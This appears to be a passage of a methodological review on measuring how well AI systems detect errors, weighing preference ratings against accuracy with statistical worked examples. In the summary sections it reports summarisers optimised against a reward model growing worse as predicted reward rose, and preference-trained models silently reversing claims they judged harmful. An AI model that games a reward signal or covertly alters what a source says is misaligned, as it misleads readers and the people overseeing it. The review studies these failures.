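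A catch should count only if the response names the actual fault, and the rule for deciding this needs to be written down in advance. Paina and colleagues ask whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) also accepts a report that describes a cause or direct consequence of the known bug. This looser rule suits a tester who sees only the web page and can't know which line of code contains the fault, but it raises recall, so scores under the two rules aren't comparable.

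Graders can also give partial credit. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws in the questions people ask them, gives 2 points for naming the core error, 1 for a related but incomplete explanation and 0 otherwise. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) has a separate verdict for critiques that correctly claim something is wrong but misidentify the error. Separate categories let a reader see how much of an assistant's score comes from rejecting flawed work without correctly identifying the flaw.

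Matching by location or keyword is not enough to show that an assistant detected an error. In one example from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, an instruction file referred to a folder that didn't exist. OpenCode mentioned the folder, but only to praise the file for describing the structure correctly. A program that searched the review for the folder's name would have wrongly counted this as a catch.

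### Correct findings that are not in the key

Most answer keys are incomplete, so a reviewer can correctly report an error that the key doesn't list. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and other pieces of work, and counted every finding that matched none of them as a false alarm. The paper acknowledges that this includes correct reports of defects that were there from the start. Under this rule, finding those defects lowers a reviewer's measured precision.

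The remedy is to check a sample of the findings that match nothing in the answer key. *GUITAR-Bench* took 20 unmatched reports from each agent, replayed the agent's actions and read the app's source code to see whether the defect was real. Paina and colleagues had a panel of language models try to reproduce the reported bugs, and the panel confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings. Precision measured against the key was below 9% for every agent, but about 85% of findings were real bugs.

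The check also showed differences between models that were mostly not visible from the key. The panel confirmed only 64% to 73% of findings from three of the nine models, including Muse Spark 1.3, compared with 89% to 95% from the other six.

A real bug may not need fixing. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents reported would still be unfixed after a decade if maintainers kept to their current pace, though maintainers may not know about some of these bugs or have time to fix them. Both precision figures are still worth reporting, because precision against the key is closer to the share of reported bugs that are worth fixing, and precision after checking is closer to the share that are real.

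If researchers add newly confirmed problems to the answer key, they should draw them from all the assistants' findings and rescore every assistant against the longer key. If they check only some assistants' findings, the key will favor those assistants.

### When the key is wrong

Suppose a test has 100 items labelled faulty, but 10 of them are sound. A perfect reviewer flags the other 90 and scores 90% recall, while a reviewer that flags everything scores 100%.

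A few bad labels matter most when reviewers are good, because real misses are then rare. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of designs and found six in which the "buggy" version was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that reviewers had seemed to miss. Three of them had also made most models appear to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source.

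Items labeled correct can contain errors. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, audited public collections of short programs that researchers use to test AI reviewers. In one collection, the released checking code defined the tests but never ran them, so 252 buggy programs passed. Farrag also found defects in 79 programs that a first audit had judged correct. Correcting the labels lowered the measured rate at which AI reviewers rejected correct programs from 16.0% to 5.9%. The true rate may be slightly higher, because Farrag searched hardest among the programs that reviewers had rejected.

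If researchers recheck only the labels that a reviewer disputes, corrections can only improve that reviewer's score. This bias is called discrepant analysis. To avoid it, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked the labels of all 90 code changes under written rules. They changed 11 labels, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. They rechecked the labels after the reviews were in, which is a weakness, but they also report their results under the original labels.

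Bad labels tend to be more common among the hardest items. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of a widely used programming benchmark, consisting of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found the same pattern in image recognition, where people judged 36% of the labels wrong in a benchmark made of images that models tend to fail. So a developer who builds a "hard" test by keeping only the items that current assistants are marked wrong on will also keep many items that the assistants got right.

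Statistical screening can show which benchmark questions to check first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses many AI models' answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's characteristics. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

### Checking the graders

Someone, or some model, has to decide whether each finding matches the key. Raw agreement between two graders can mislead, because graders who say "yes" to almost everything will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

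`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In Mahmud's check of explanations, two language models agreed on 93% of items, but kappa was only 0.54. Nearly all the explanations were good, so chance would have produced agreement of about 85%. Paina and colleagues graded findings by hand and also agreed with their panel on 93%, but kappa was 0.77 because chance would have produced agreement of only about 70%.

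Low agreement between checkers can make an audit useless. Paina and colleagues asked an AI agent to look for mistakes in their key and also checked 100 entries by hand. The agent rejected 17 of the 100 and the human check rejected 12, with only 6 in common. Because agreement was so low (a kappa of 0.29), the researchers could not reliably tell which entries to remove, so they kept them all.

Graders can also agree and both be wrong. The two graders in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* are both Claude models, and they agreed on 96.9% of reports. The researchers therefore checked 25 agreements and 25 disagreements by hand. All 25 agreements were correct, although a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as 11%. The stronger model was right in 21 of the 25 disagreements.

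Mahmud used graders from two companies, and both graded explanations from their own company's models more leniently, by up to 9 percentage points. A person then checked all 50 explanations that the graders had marked as false claims and confirmed 48. Because the person did not check the explanations that the graders had accepted, any false ones among them would have been missed. Checking a random sample of those would have helped.

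Graders do better with a reliable reference. Lan and colleagues found that GPT-4's grades tracked human judgements closely when it could refer to the expert-corrected critiques, and much less closely when it could not.

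## How to test whether the two measures disagree

A preference leaderboard and an error-detection leaderboard can rank the same assistants in opposite orders simply because they use different tasks. *RehearsalBench* (2026), for example, tests how well language models predict what happens when a company makes a change. Arena's text leaderboard put 60% of 55 pairs of models in the same order as their scores on real company changes, compared with about 50% for guessing and 67% for ranking the models by price. Arena voters may reward the wrong things, or they may mostly ask about other matters, and nobody can tell which from the two rankings alone. To find out, researchers need to measure preference and error detection on the same responses.

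### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a team is choosing between assistants A and B as code reviewers. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The team plants one bug in each of 200 short programs, then proceeds as follows.

1. Both assistants review all 200 programs under the same instructions.
2. Programmers read the two reviews of a program side by side, in random order and without the assistants' names, and choose the better one. Nobody tells them that the program contains a planted bug.
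3. Other people, who never see the votes, check whether each review names the planted bug.
4. The team joins the results in one table, with a row for each program that shows whether A caught the bug, whether B caught it and which review won.

If raters knew about the planted bugs, they would look for them, and the preference vote would become a second detection test. Different people score detection because someone who has just chosen a review may be generous when deciding whether a vague remark in it counts as catching a bug. That would make the two measures seem to agree more than they do.

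As an extra precaution against order effects, *mimeo* (2026) judges every pair of answers twice, with the positions swapped the second time, and averages the results. With human raters, a different person should do the second judgement, since the first rater may remember their choice.

### Is A really the better detector?

A catches 120 of the 200 bugs and B catches 96. They both catch 76 of the same bugs and both miss 60, so those 136 programs can't show which assistant detects more. The evidence is in the other 64 programs, where only A catches the bug in 44 and only B catches it in 20. If the assistants were equally good, we would expect about 32 each. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

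`(44 − 20)² / (44 + 20) = 576 / 64 = 9.0`

Two equally good assistants would produce a split at least this uneven in only about 0.3% of such experiments (p is about 0.003).

The test has several versions, which can lead to different conclusions in close cases. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 161 cancer patients, of whom 16 improved on a yes-or-no measure after a treatment and 6 got worse. The plain version above gives a p of 0.033 and the "exact" version gives 0.053, so only the plain version's result is below the usual 0.05 cut-off. The exact version is too cautious, and Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p test. Its rate of false positives never exceeded the intended 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they tried. The plain version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more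 than 0.4 percentage points. In the code-review example, all three versions give a p between 0.002 and 0.005.

Using the same programs for both assistants also makes the test more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students' exam results. If one scores 50% on this year's exam and the other 60% on last year's, last year's exam may just have been easier. If they sat the same exam, the gap means more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of the difference, which is its typical chance variation:

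`SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)`

Here r is the correlation between the two assistants' results on the same items. In the example, r is 0.38 and each assistant's catch rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points. The 95% interval for A's lead is 4 to 20 points. If A and B had reviewed different programs, r would be zero, and the team would have needed about 320 programs per assistant for the same precision. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this paired analysis to more than two models.

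These calculations assume that the 200 results are independent. If the team had instead planted four bugs in each of 50 long programs, an assistant that misunderstood one program might miss all four of its bugs. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Five raters' votes on the same pair of reviews are also related, so they should not count as five separate tasks.

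### Is B really preferred?

Raters choose B's review for 116 of the 200 programs, or 58%. If they had no preference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

The team can conclude that the measures disagree only if both results are clear and in opposite directions. If A is clearly better at detection but raters favor B by only 104 to 96, that isn't enough, because such a close vote is compatible with a slight preference for A. Small studies will usually miss a real disagreement. With 50 programs and the same percentages, p would be about 0.13 for detection and 0.26 for preference, so neither result would be clear.

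### Joining the votes to the catches

The two totals show that the measures disagree but not why. For that, the team needs the joined results:

| Who caught the planted bug | Programs | Raters preferred A | Raters preferred B | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 44 | 24 | 20 | 45% |
| Only B | 20 | 3 | 17 | 85% |
| Both or neither | 136 | 57 | 79 | 58% |
| All | 200 | 84 | 116 | 58% |

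Raters respond to whether an assistant catches the bug. B wins 85% of the time when only B caught it and 45% when only A did, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.003). If raters had ignored catches, B's win rate would have been about the same in every row.

Yet B wins overall, mainly because of the 136 programs on which the assistants did equally well at detection. If raters had chosen the review with the catch whenever only one had it, B would have lost all 44 programs in the first row and won all 20 in the second. With its 79 wins from the third row, B would still have had 99 of 200 votes, almost a tie, so A could not have won clearly however much these raters cared about catches.

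So the team should find out why raters like B's reviews when detection is equal. The reviews may be better written, raise fewer false alarms, or include useful advice that the answer key doesn't cover. The team may want more data first, because B's lead on these 136 programs is only borderline evidence on its own (p ≈ 0.06).

### How often does the preferred response do worse?

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) defines two rates for this kind of joined data and applies them to clinicians' judgements of medical answers. The contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response scores lower than the other on an error or safety measure. The non-informativeness rate is the share in which the preferred response scores no higher, so it also counts ties.

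In the code-review example, the preferred review missed a bug that the other review caught in 23 of 200 comparisons, a contradiction rate of 11.5%. B won 20 of these although only A had caught the bug, and A won the other 3 although only B had. Adding the 136 ties gives a non-informativeness rate of 79.5%.

Neither figure means much without a baseline. If raters had flipped a coin, we would expect 32 contradictions, a rate of 16%, and a non-informativeness rate of 84%. The real raters did only somewhat better. Contradictions are therefore worth reporting as a share of the comparisons where they were possible, which here is 23 out of 64, or 36%, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

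Both rates depend on how finely people score the responses. A review either catches the planted bug or doesn't, so ties are common. A five-point scale would have produced fewer ties and left more room for contradictions, even with the same reviews and votes. This makes it risky to compare the rates between studies.

The two measures can disagree overall even when the contradiction rate is low. If raters had always preferred the assistant that caught an error the other missed, and B had won 85 of the 136 error-detection ties, there would have been no contradictions, but B would still have won 105 to 95.

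Who does the scoring also matters. Elhassan and colleagues compare a clinician's choice with scores from the same clinician, so a contradiction means that the clinician preferred a response they had scored as less safe. When other people do the scoring, as in the code-review example, a contradiction may just mean that the rater missed the bug. The contradiction rate will probably be lower when the same person chooses and scores, since people tend to give generous scores to responses they like.

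### Comparing rankings of many assistants

With more than two assistants, researchers often rank them once by preference and once by detection and ask how well the rankings match. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ ("rho"), is a common measure:

`ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))`

Here n is the number of assistants, d is the difference between an assistant's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

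A dozen models provide only a weak test. Suppose 12 models have a ρ of 0.5, which looks like moderate agreement. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, describe the standard formula for a 95% interval:

`tanh(arctanh(ρ) ± 1.96 × √(1 + ρ²/2) / √(n − 3))`

In this example, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.85, so the data are consistent with both a slight tendency to prefer worse detectors and a strong tendency to prefer better ones. With 12 models, ρ has to be above about 0.6 for the interval to exclude zero. Collecting more votes would make each model's position more certain but wouldn't increase the number of models.

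The formula also assumes well-behaved data. Deutsch, Dror and Roth found it more reliable to recalculate the correlation many times on random resamples of both the systems and the documents. They applied this method to 16 summarising systems and ROUGE-2, an automatic score based on the word pairs that a summary shares with one written by a person. The interval for a related measure of rank agreement ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might order between 9% and 54% of pairs of systems differently from human judges.

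The choice of models can also make the two measures seem to agree more than they do. If a list includes some terrible models, people will dislike them and the models will detect few errors, so the two rankings will match at the bottom even if they differ at the top. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked only at pairs of systems whose scores on another version of ROUGE were less than half a point apart. Half a point was the average improvement that recent papers reported. For these close pairs, the score had almost no correlation with human judgements. A buyer choosing between two good assistants is making a similarly close comparison.

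This may help reconcile some conflicting findings. Remeli and Hardt argue in *Correct Looks Better* that pairwise comparisons can reveal which models are more accurate. That can be true across a wide range of models even if the comparisons rank the two best in the wrong order. A few test items can also greatly affect how closely two rankings agree. In *RehearsalBench*, the correlation between two rankings of 12 models was 0.92, but it fell to 0.73 when the researchers left out two changes at US banks.

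### Finding the cause

When the measures disagree, there are at least seven possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Possible cause | Sign that points to it | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The result changes when the assistants answer again, or differs between random halves of the tasks | Add tasks, and compare one assistant with itself |
| Different task mixes | The disagreement shrinks within each type of task | Give both assistants the same tasks and measure both signals on them |
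| A different flagging threshold | The assistant that catches more also raises more false alarms | Add error-free items, then compare the assistants at the same false-alarm rate |
| Surface features | The preferred assistant also wins when detection is equal, especially when its response is longer or better formatted | Re-rate with length and formatting matched |
| Errors raters cannot see | Raters can't name the error when asked, and specialists vote differently | Re-rate with the error pointed out |
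| Errors raters see but think minor | Raters name the error but choose the other response anyway | Ask raters and experts how serious each error is |
| A faulty answer key | Much of the difference comes from items whose labels experts dispute | Have experts recheck labels without seeing the results |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model. In the code-review example, the team could have A review every program twice and send both reviews to the raters. Any difference between the two must be due to chance, so the comparison shows how big a difference chance can produce. The paper's method also includes cases with a known effect. For example, the team could show raters one of A's reviews with and without the sentence that names the bug. If the raters don't prefer the complete version, the team can learn little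 about detection from their votes.

Averaging over several answers also reduces noise. Wang calculates that on a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 8 percentage points for the result to be significant, even with paired analysis. Averaging over many answers to each problem lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. But each vote is about a particular response, so the joined table must record whether that response caught the bug rather than the assistant's overall catch rate.

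A and B may differ in how readily they report a bug, but the team has no false-alarm rates yet because all 200 programs contain one. Suppose it adds 100 correct programs, and A reports a serious bug in 40 of them and B in 10. B would then be better at telling buggy programs from correct ones, with a d′ of about 1.2 against 0.5 for A, and raters who preferred B may have been reacting to A's false alarms.

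**Surface features.** A regression on length and formatting, like the one Fradkin and colleagues ran on Arena votes, is a simple first check. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did something similar with 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. Adjusting for length, formatting and language features such as vocabulary variety moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But Zilinskas and colleagues did not show that the adjusted rankings match models' capabilities any better, and they warn that adjusting for length can remove a real sign of quality.

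An experiment is more convincing. An editor can rewrite both reviews to the same length and format while keeping every claim, and a second person can check that the substance is unchanged. New raters then choose between the edited versions. In the example, the 136 programs with equal detection are the best place to start. If B's win rate there falls from 58% to about 50%, presentation probably explains most of its lead.

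Raters can miss errors or think them minor. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked a sample of people's conversations with language models and found at least one error in 9 of the 12 responses that made factual claims. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed correct answers as propaganda, so we can't always predict how a rater will judge an answer from whether it is correct.

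To find out whether raters missed the bugs, the team could give new raters the 44 programs where only A caught the bug, and show only half of the raters a note explaining it. If B wins 20 of the 44 without the note but only 8 with it, the original raters probably missed many of the bugs. If B still wins about 20 with the note, raters either think the bugs are minor or think B's other strengths outweigh them. Asking raters how serious each bug is would help separate these explanations.

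Re-rating only the 20 programs where B won despite missing the bug would make the note seem more effective than it was, because some of those votes were close calls that would go to A the second time even without the note. The note may also hint at which answer the team wants. To measure how much a note alone changes votes, a third group could see a note about some trivial but correct point in A's review.

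**The answer key may be faulty.** *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports that a hand check of 80 machine-written test questions found six faulty ones (7.5%). A language model asked to find faulty questions flagged five, but only three of them were among those six. If 7.5% of the planted "bugs" in the example were harmless, that would be 15 programs. If these were spread evenly, they would barely change the result. But if A tended to report harmless code as faulty, all 15 could be among the 44 programs that only A "caught". A's lead would then be 29 to 20, which could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2), and there would be no clear disagreement to explain.

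## Summaries

People often read a summary to avoid reading the source, and without the source they can judge only how clear, complete and plausible the summary seems. Their preference ratings may therefore be a poor measure of its errors. To detect errors, a checker has to compare the summary with the source and count the claims that are unsupported or distorted and the important points that are missing. Researchers call a summary faithful if it contains nothing the source doesn't support, so a faithful summary can still repeat the source's mistakes.

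### Checking a summary claim by claim

Suppose the source is this invented news item:

> Researchers asked 60 adults over 65 with mild insomnia to take an evening walk and compared them with 60 who did not. After one month, the walkers fell asleep 11 minutes sooner on average. After three months, the difference had disappeared. Four walkers were hurt in falls.

Assistant A writes: "An evening walk helps older people fall asleep. In a study of 120 adults over 65, walkers fell asleep 11 minutes sooner on average." Assistant B writes: "Among 120 adults over 65 with mild insomnia, those asked to take an evening walk fell asleep 11 minutes sooner on average after one month, but not after three. Four walkers were hurt in falls."

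A's summary is smoother and gives a clear message, so many readers who haven't seen the source would probably prefer it. A checker takes three steps:

1. Split the summary into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own.
2. Find the part of the source that bears on each claim, and decide whether it supports the claim.
3. List the important points in the source, and note which ones the summary leaves out.

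| Claim in A's summary | What the source says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An evening walk helps older people fall asleep | It helped people with mild insomnia, but not after three months | Overstated |
| The study had 120 adults over 65 | 60 walkers and 60 others | Supported |
| Walkers fell asleep 11 minutes sooner on average | True after one month only | Debatable |

A also doesn't mention the falls or that the benefit disappeared. To avoid counting the missing three-month result twice, the checker should decide in advance whether it is an omission or part of the overstatement. B's summary has no errors or important omissions.

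*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has separate labels for debatable cases and for sentences that depend on outside knowledge. Two people check each sentence with a tool that shows them the relevant parts of the source, because finding those parts takes the most time. Five language models then label most of the sentences too, and if any of them disagrees with the human label, the researchers treat that label as a possible mistake.

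A claim in a summary may be true and useful even if it isn't in the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that human writers more often add outside facts to give context, while language models more often make them up. A checker who counts every added fact as an error is therefore unfair to the human writers.

Checkers also need to judge each claim separately, because a single verdict on a whole summary can hide errors. In principle, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole, and compared those labels with five language models' verdicts on each sentence. In two collections, the human labels consistently matched the average verdict across sentences more closely than the verdict on the worst sentence. The evidence from the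 other two was mixed.

All five models flagged a sentence as unsupported in 2% to 40% of the "faithful" summaries, depending on the collection. A person checked 78 of these sentences and found that 61 were unsupported. So some whole-summary faithfulness labels are partly overall impressions, much like preference ratings, and a study that compares the two may find more agreement than there is.

### Training summarisers on preferences

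Before InstructGPT, OpenAI used much the same method to train a summariser on preference ratings. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts and trained language models on the raters' choices. Raters preferred summaries from one of these models to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

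The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for part of the gain. After an adjustment for length, raters preferred these summaries to the authors' summaries about 5 percentage points less often, but still chose the larger preference-trained model's summaries about 65% of the time.

Raters also scored each summary from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points and ease of reading. The preference-trained models scored higher on all three, most clearly on coverage. Preference and accuracy improved together here, although raters judged the accuracy of each summary as a whole rather than counting errors claim by claim.

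The care that went into the ratings may have helped. In an earlier project, raters liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. These raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

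The gains did not last under stronger optimisation. The researchers trained several summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With light training, raters liked the summaries more. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but raters liked the summaries less and less. This was a conflict between human preference and a model of it, and the raters themselves could see that the summaries had become worse.

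When the researchers reversed who did what in a summary, the larger reward model chose the original 97% of the time. But when a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model chose the better version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human raters. These tests suggest that the model had learned to notice some serious distortions but favoured length more than people did.

ROUGE, an automatic measure of content that rewards word overlap with a human-written summary, was no safer as a training target than the reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

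### Do readers use the source?

Even readers who have the source may not use it much. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers score summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems. In one task, the workers saw only the summaries and rated how much they liked them. In another, they also had the article and rated how well each summary covered its important information. The two scores had a correlation of 0.93 across the systems, and both rose with the length of the summaries.

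For a more controlled measure of content, the researchers then split a human-written reference summary of each article into single facts, and crowdworkers checked which of those facts each system's summary contained. The content score was the share of facts present, with a penalty for summaries longer than the reference. Crowdworkers agreed far more on this task than on the coverage scores. The content and coverage scores had a correlation of −0.09, but with only 12 systems the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

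In a smaller comparison of four systems, crowdworkers gave GPT-3 the highest coverage score, 3.76 out of 5, but its summaries contained the smallest share of the reference facts, 27%. Another system, BRIO, scored 3.49, and its summaries contained 43%.

Liu and colleagues show that people's scores for coverage may largely reflect what they like in any summary, but not that people prefer false summaries. A fact can be missing from the reference and still be important, and crowdworkers liked the reference summaries least. GPT-3 may have chosen different facts that readers found more useful.

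Readers sometimes mark summaries down for errors. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked people to choose the best and worst of three summaries for each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles. GPT-3's summary was the majority's favourite for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. BRIO's summary was the majority's least favourite for 56% of the BBC articles, and people often said it was misleading or wrong.

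BRIO's errors on BBC articles likely come from its training data. The version that wrote those summaries was trained on articles whose first sentence had been removed and used as the summary. That sentence can contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so the model may have learned to add facts that were not in the text.

Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries, so preference and accuracy agreed. They had told people to check facts carefully and mark down false summaries, which may have contributed to this agreement. But on a separate set of CNN articles, GPT-3 scored lowest of four systems on four of five automatic measures of factual accuracy. Researchers had trained some of these measures on older reference summaries and tested them on the errors of older systems. If Goyal and colleagues had relied on these scores, they could have reported a conflict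 between preference and accuracy that was caused by flaws in the measures.

### Showing people the flaws

If readers overrate summaries because they miss the flaws, pointing the flaws out should help. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to critique summaries, using human-written critiques as examples. Each summary answered a question about a text. In one example, the summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the kingdom is in the video game *Minecraft*.

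In the main experiment, people wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the same model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. The person who wrote each misleading summary decided whether others had caught the flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

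| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws caught in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws and didn't take appreciably longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but people also found more serious errors and inaccuracies. In the misleading summaries, recall rose while precision barely changed. Even with the critiques, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

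The lower ratings suggest that people had liked some summaries partly because they had missed the flaws. But eight criticisms could make a summary seem worse even if none mattered, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some were nitpicks.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising their own. They could use critiques to improve their summaries, while small models could not. People still found human-written critiques helpful more often than the best model's.

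The researchers also tested whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. They had a model write two summaries of the same text and chose between them in two ways:

- **Detection:** the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate.
- **Critique:** the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged how serious the valid criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

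Choosing by detection gave better summaries than choosing by critique, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". The paper also raises a less striking explanation, that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often have flaws without identifying any flaw in the summary it is judging. For adding numbers and answering questions about a text, choosing by critique worked better.

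These summaries were fairly easy to check, taking people up to about ten minutes each, so the experiment provides little evidence about help with harder material. OpenAI's later critic model, CriticGPT, critiques code.

### Overstatement in current summaries

More recent studies find that language models often make a source's conclusions sound broader or more certain than they are. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers or abstracts. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: statements about a whole group without a number or limit, findings stated in the present tense, and recommendations for action. Assistant A's "An evening walk helps older people fall asleep" is an example of the first two.

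Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When ChatGPT-4o was asked to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. With the same request, DeepSeek's number rose from 46 to 87, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's readers.

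Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "improved" to "improves" as broader without judging whether the evidence justified it, so these figures are not simple error rates. They tested the newest of these models in March 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

Newer systems still overstate, at least when they combine many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another looked for evidence against it or limits on it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The ranges below cover four sets of research questions.

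| System | Conclusions materially overstated (3–5) | Conclusions severely overstated (4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

In one case, a report called one approach to generating images more promising than another. It cited a paper in which people preferred images from the first approach, but that approach scored lower on a benchmark in the same paper. A reader who checked only for a supporting citation would have found one. The study did not measure which reports readers preferred, so it can't show whether overstatement makes a report more popular.

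Models also change claims they treat as false or harmful. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim. In most pairs, the claim was true in one version and false in the other. All the models tested were less faithful when summarising the version they treated as false or harmful. Some reversed the document's claim without telling the reader.

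Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of one open model, Tülu 3 70B, from different stages of training. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the version trained on example answers summarised the claim faithfully 91% of the time and silently reversed it 6% of the time. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model was faithful 36% of the time and reversed the claim 47% of the time. The researchers suggest that the preference data penalised answers that repeated harmful claims. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate experiment, preference training widened the gap in faithfulness even without safety data.

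A rater might reasonably prefer a summary that doesn't spread a dangerous falsehood. But that summary would mislead someone who needs to know what the document says, such as a moderator or a historian. An accurate summary with a separate warning would serve both purposes, and the study counts it as faithful.

### Preference and accuracy on the same summaries

Authorship labels can affect which summaries people prefer. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 55% of readers who knew who had written each research abstract chose a human-written one that a language model had edited. Readers who had to guess showed no clear preference among human-written, edited and fully generated abstracts.

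Medical studies offer some of the most direct comparisons, because clinicians can judge both quality and errors. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared an expert's summary of the research on a question with summaries by three language models, and scored each for factual errors and omissions. They ranked the expert's summary first in 52% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. They correctly identified the expert's summary in 64% of cases, but several said the expert's wasn't always the most helpful.

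Summaries with similar numbers of errors can still get different ratings. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians reviewed AI-written and clinician-written summaries of 70 simulated patient records. They reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones, but gave the AI's summary the higher overall rating in only 25 cases. When they preferred the AI's summary, they often mentioned that it left out less or used language suitable for sharing with the patient.

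An overall score can also hide an important difference. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital, which clinicians scored without knowing who had written them. The AI's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. When the researchers added up the three scores, the totals did not differ. Yet both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. The total gives completeness and conciseness equal weight, but for a doctor taking over a patient's care, a missing detail may matter much more than a few extra lines.

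## Critiques of AI answers

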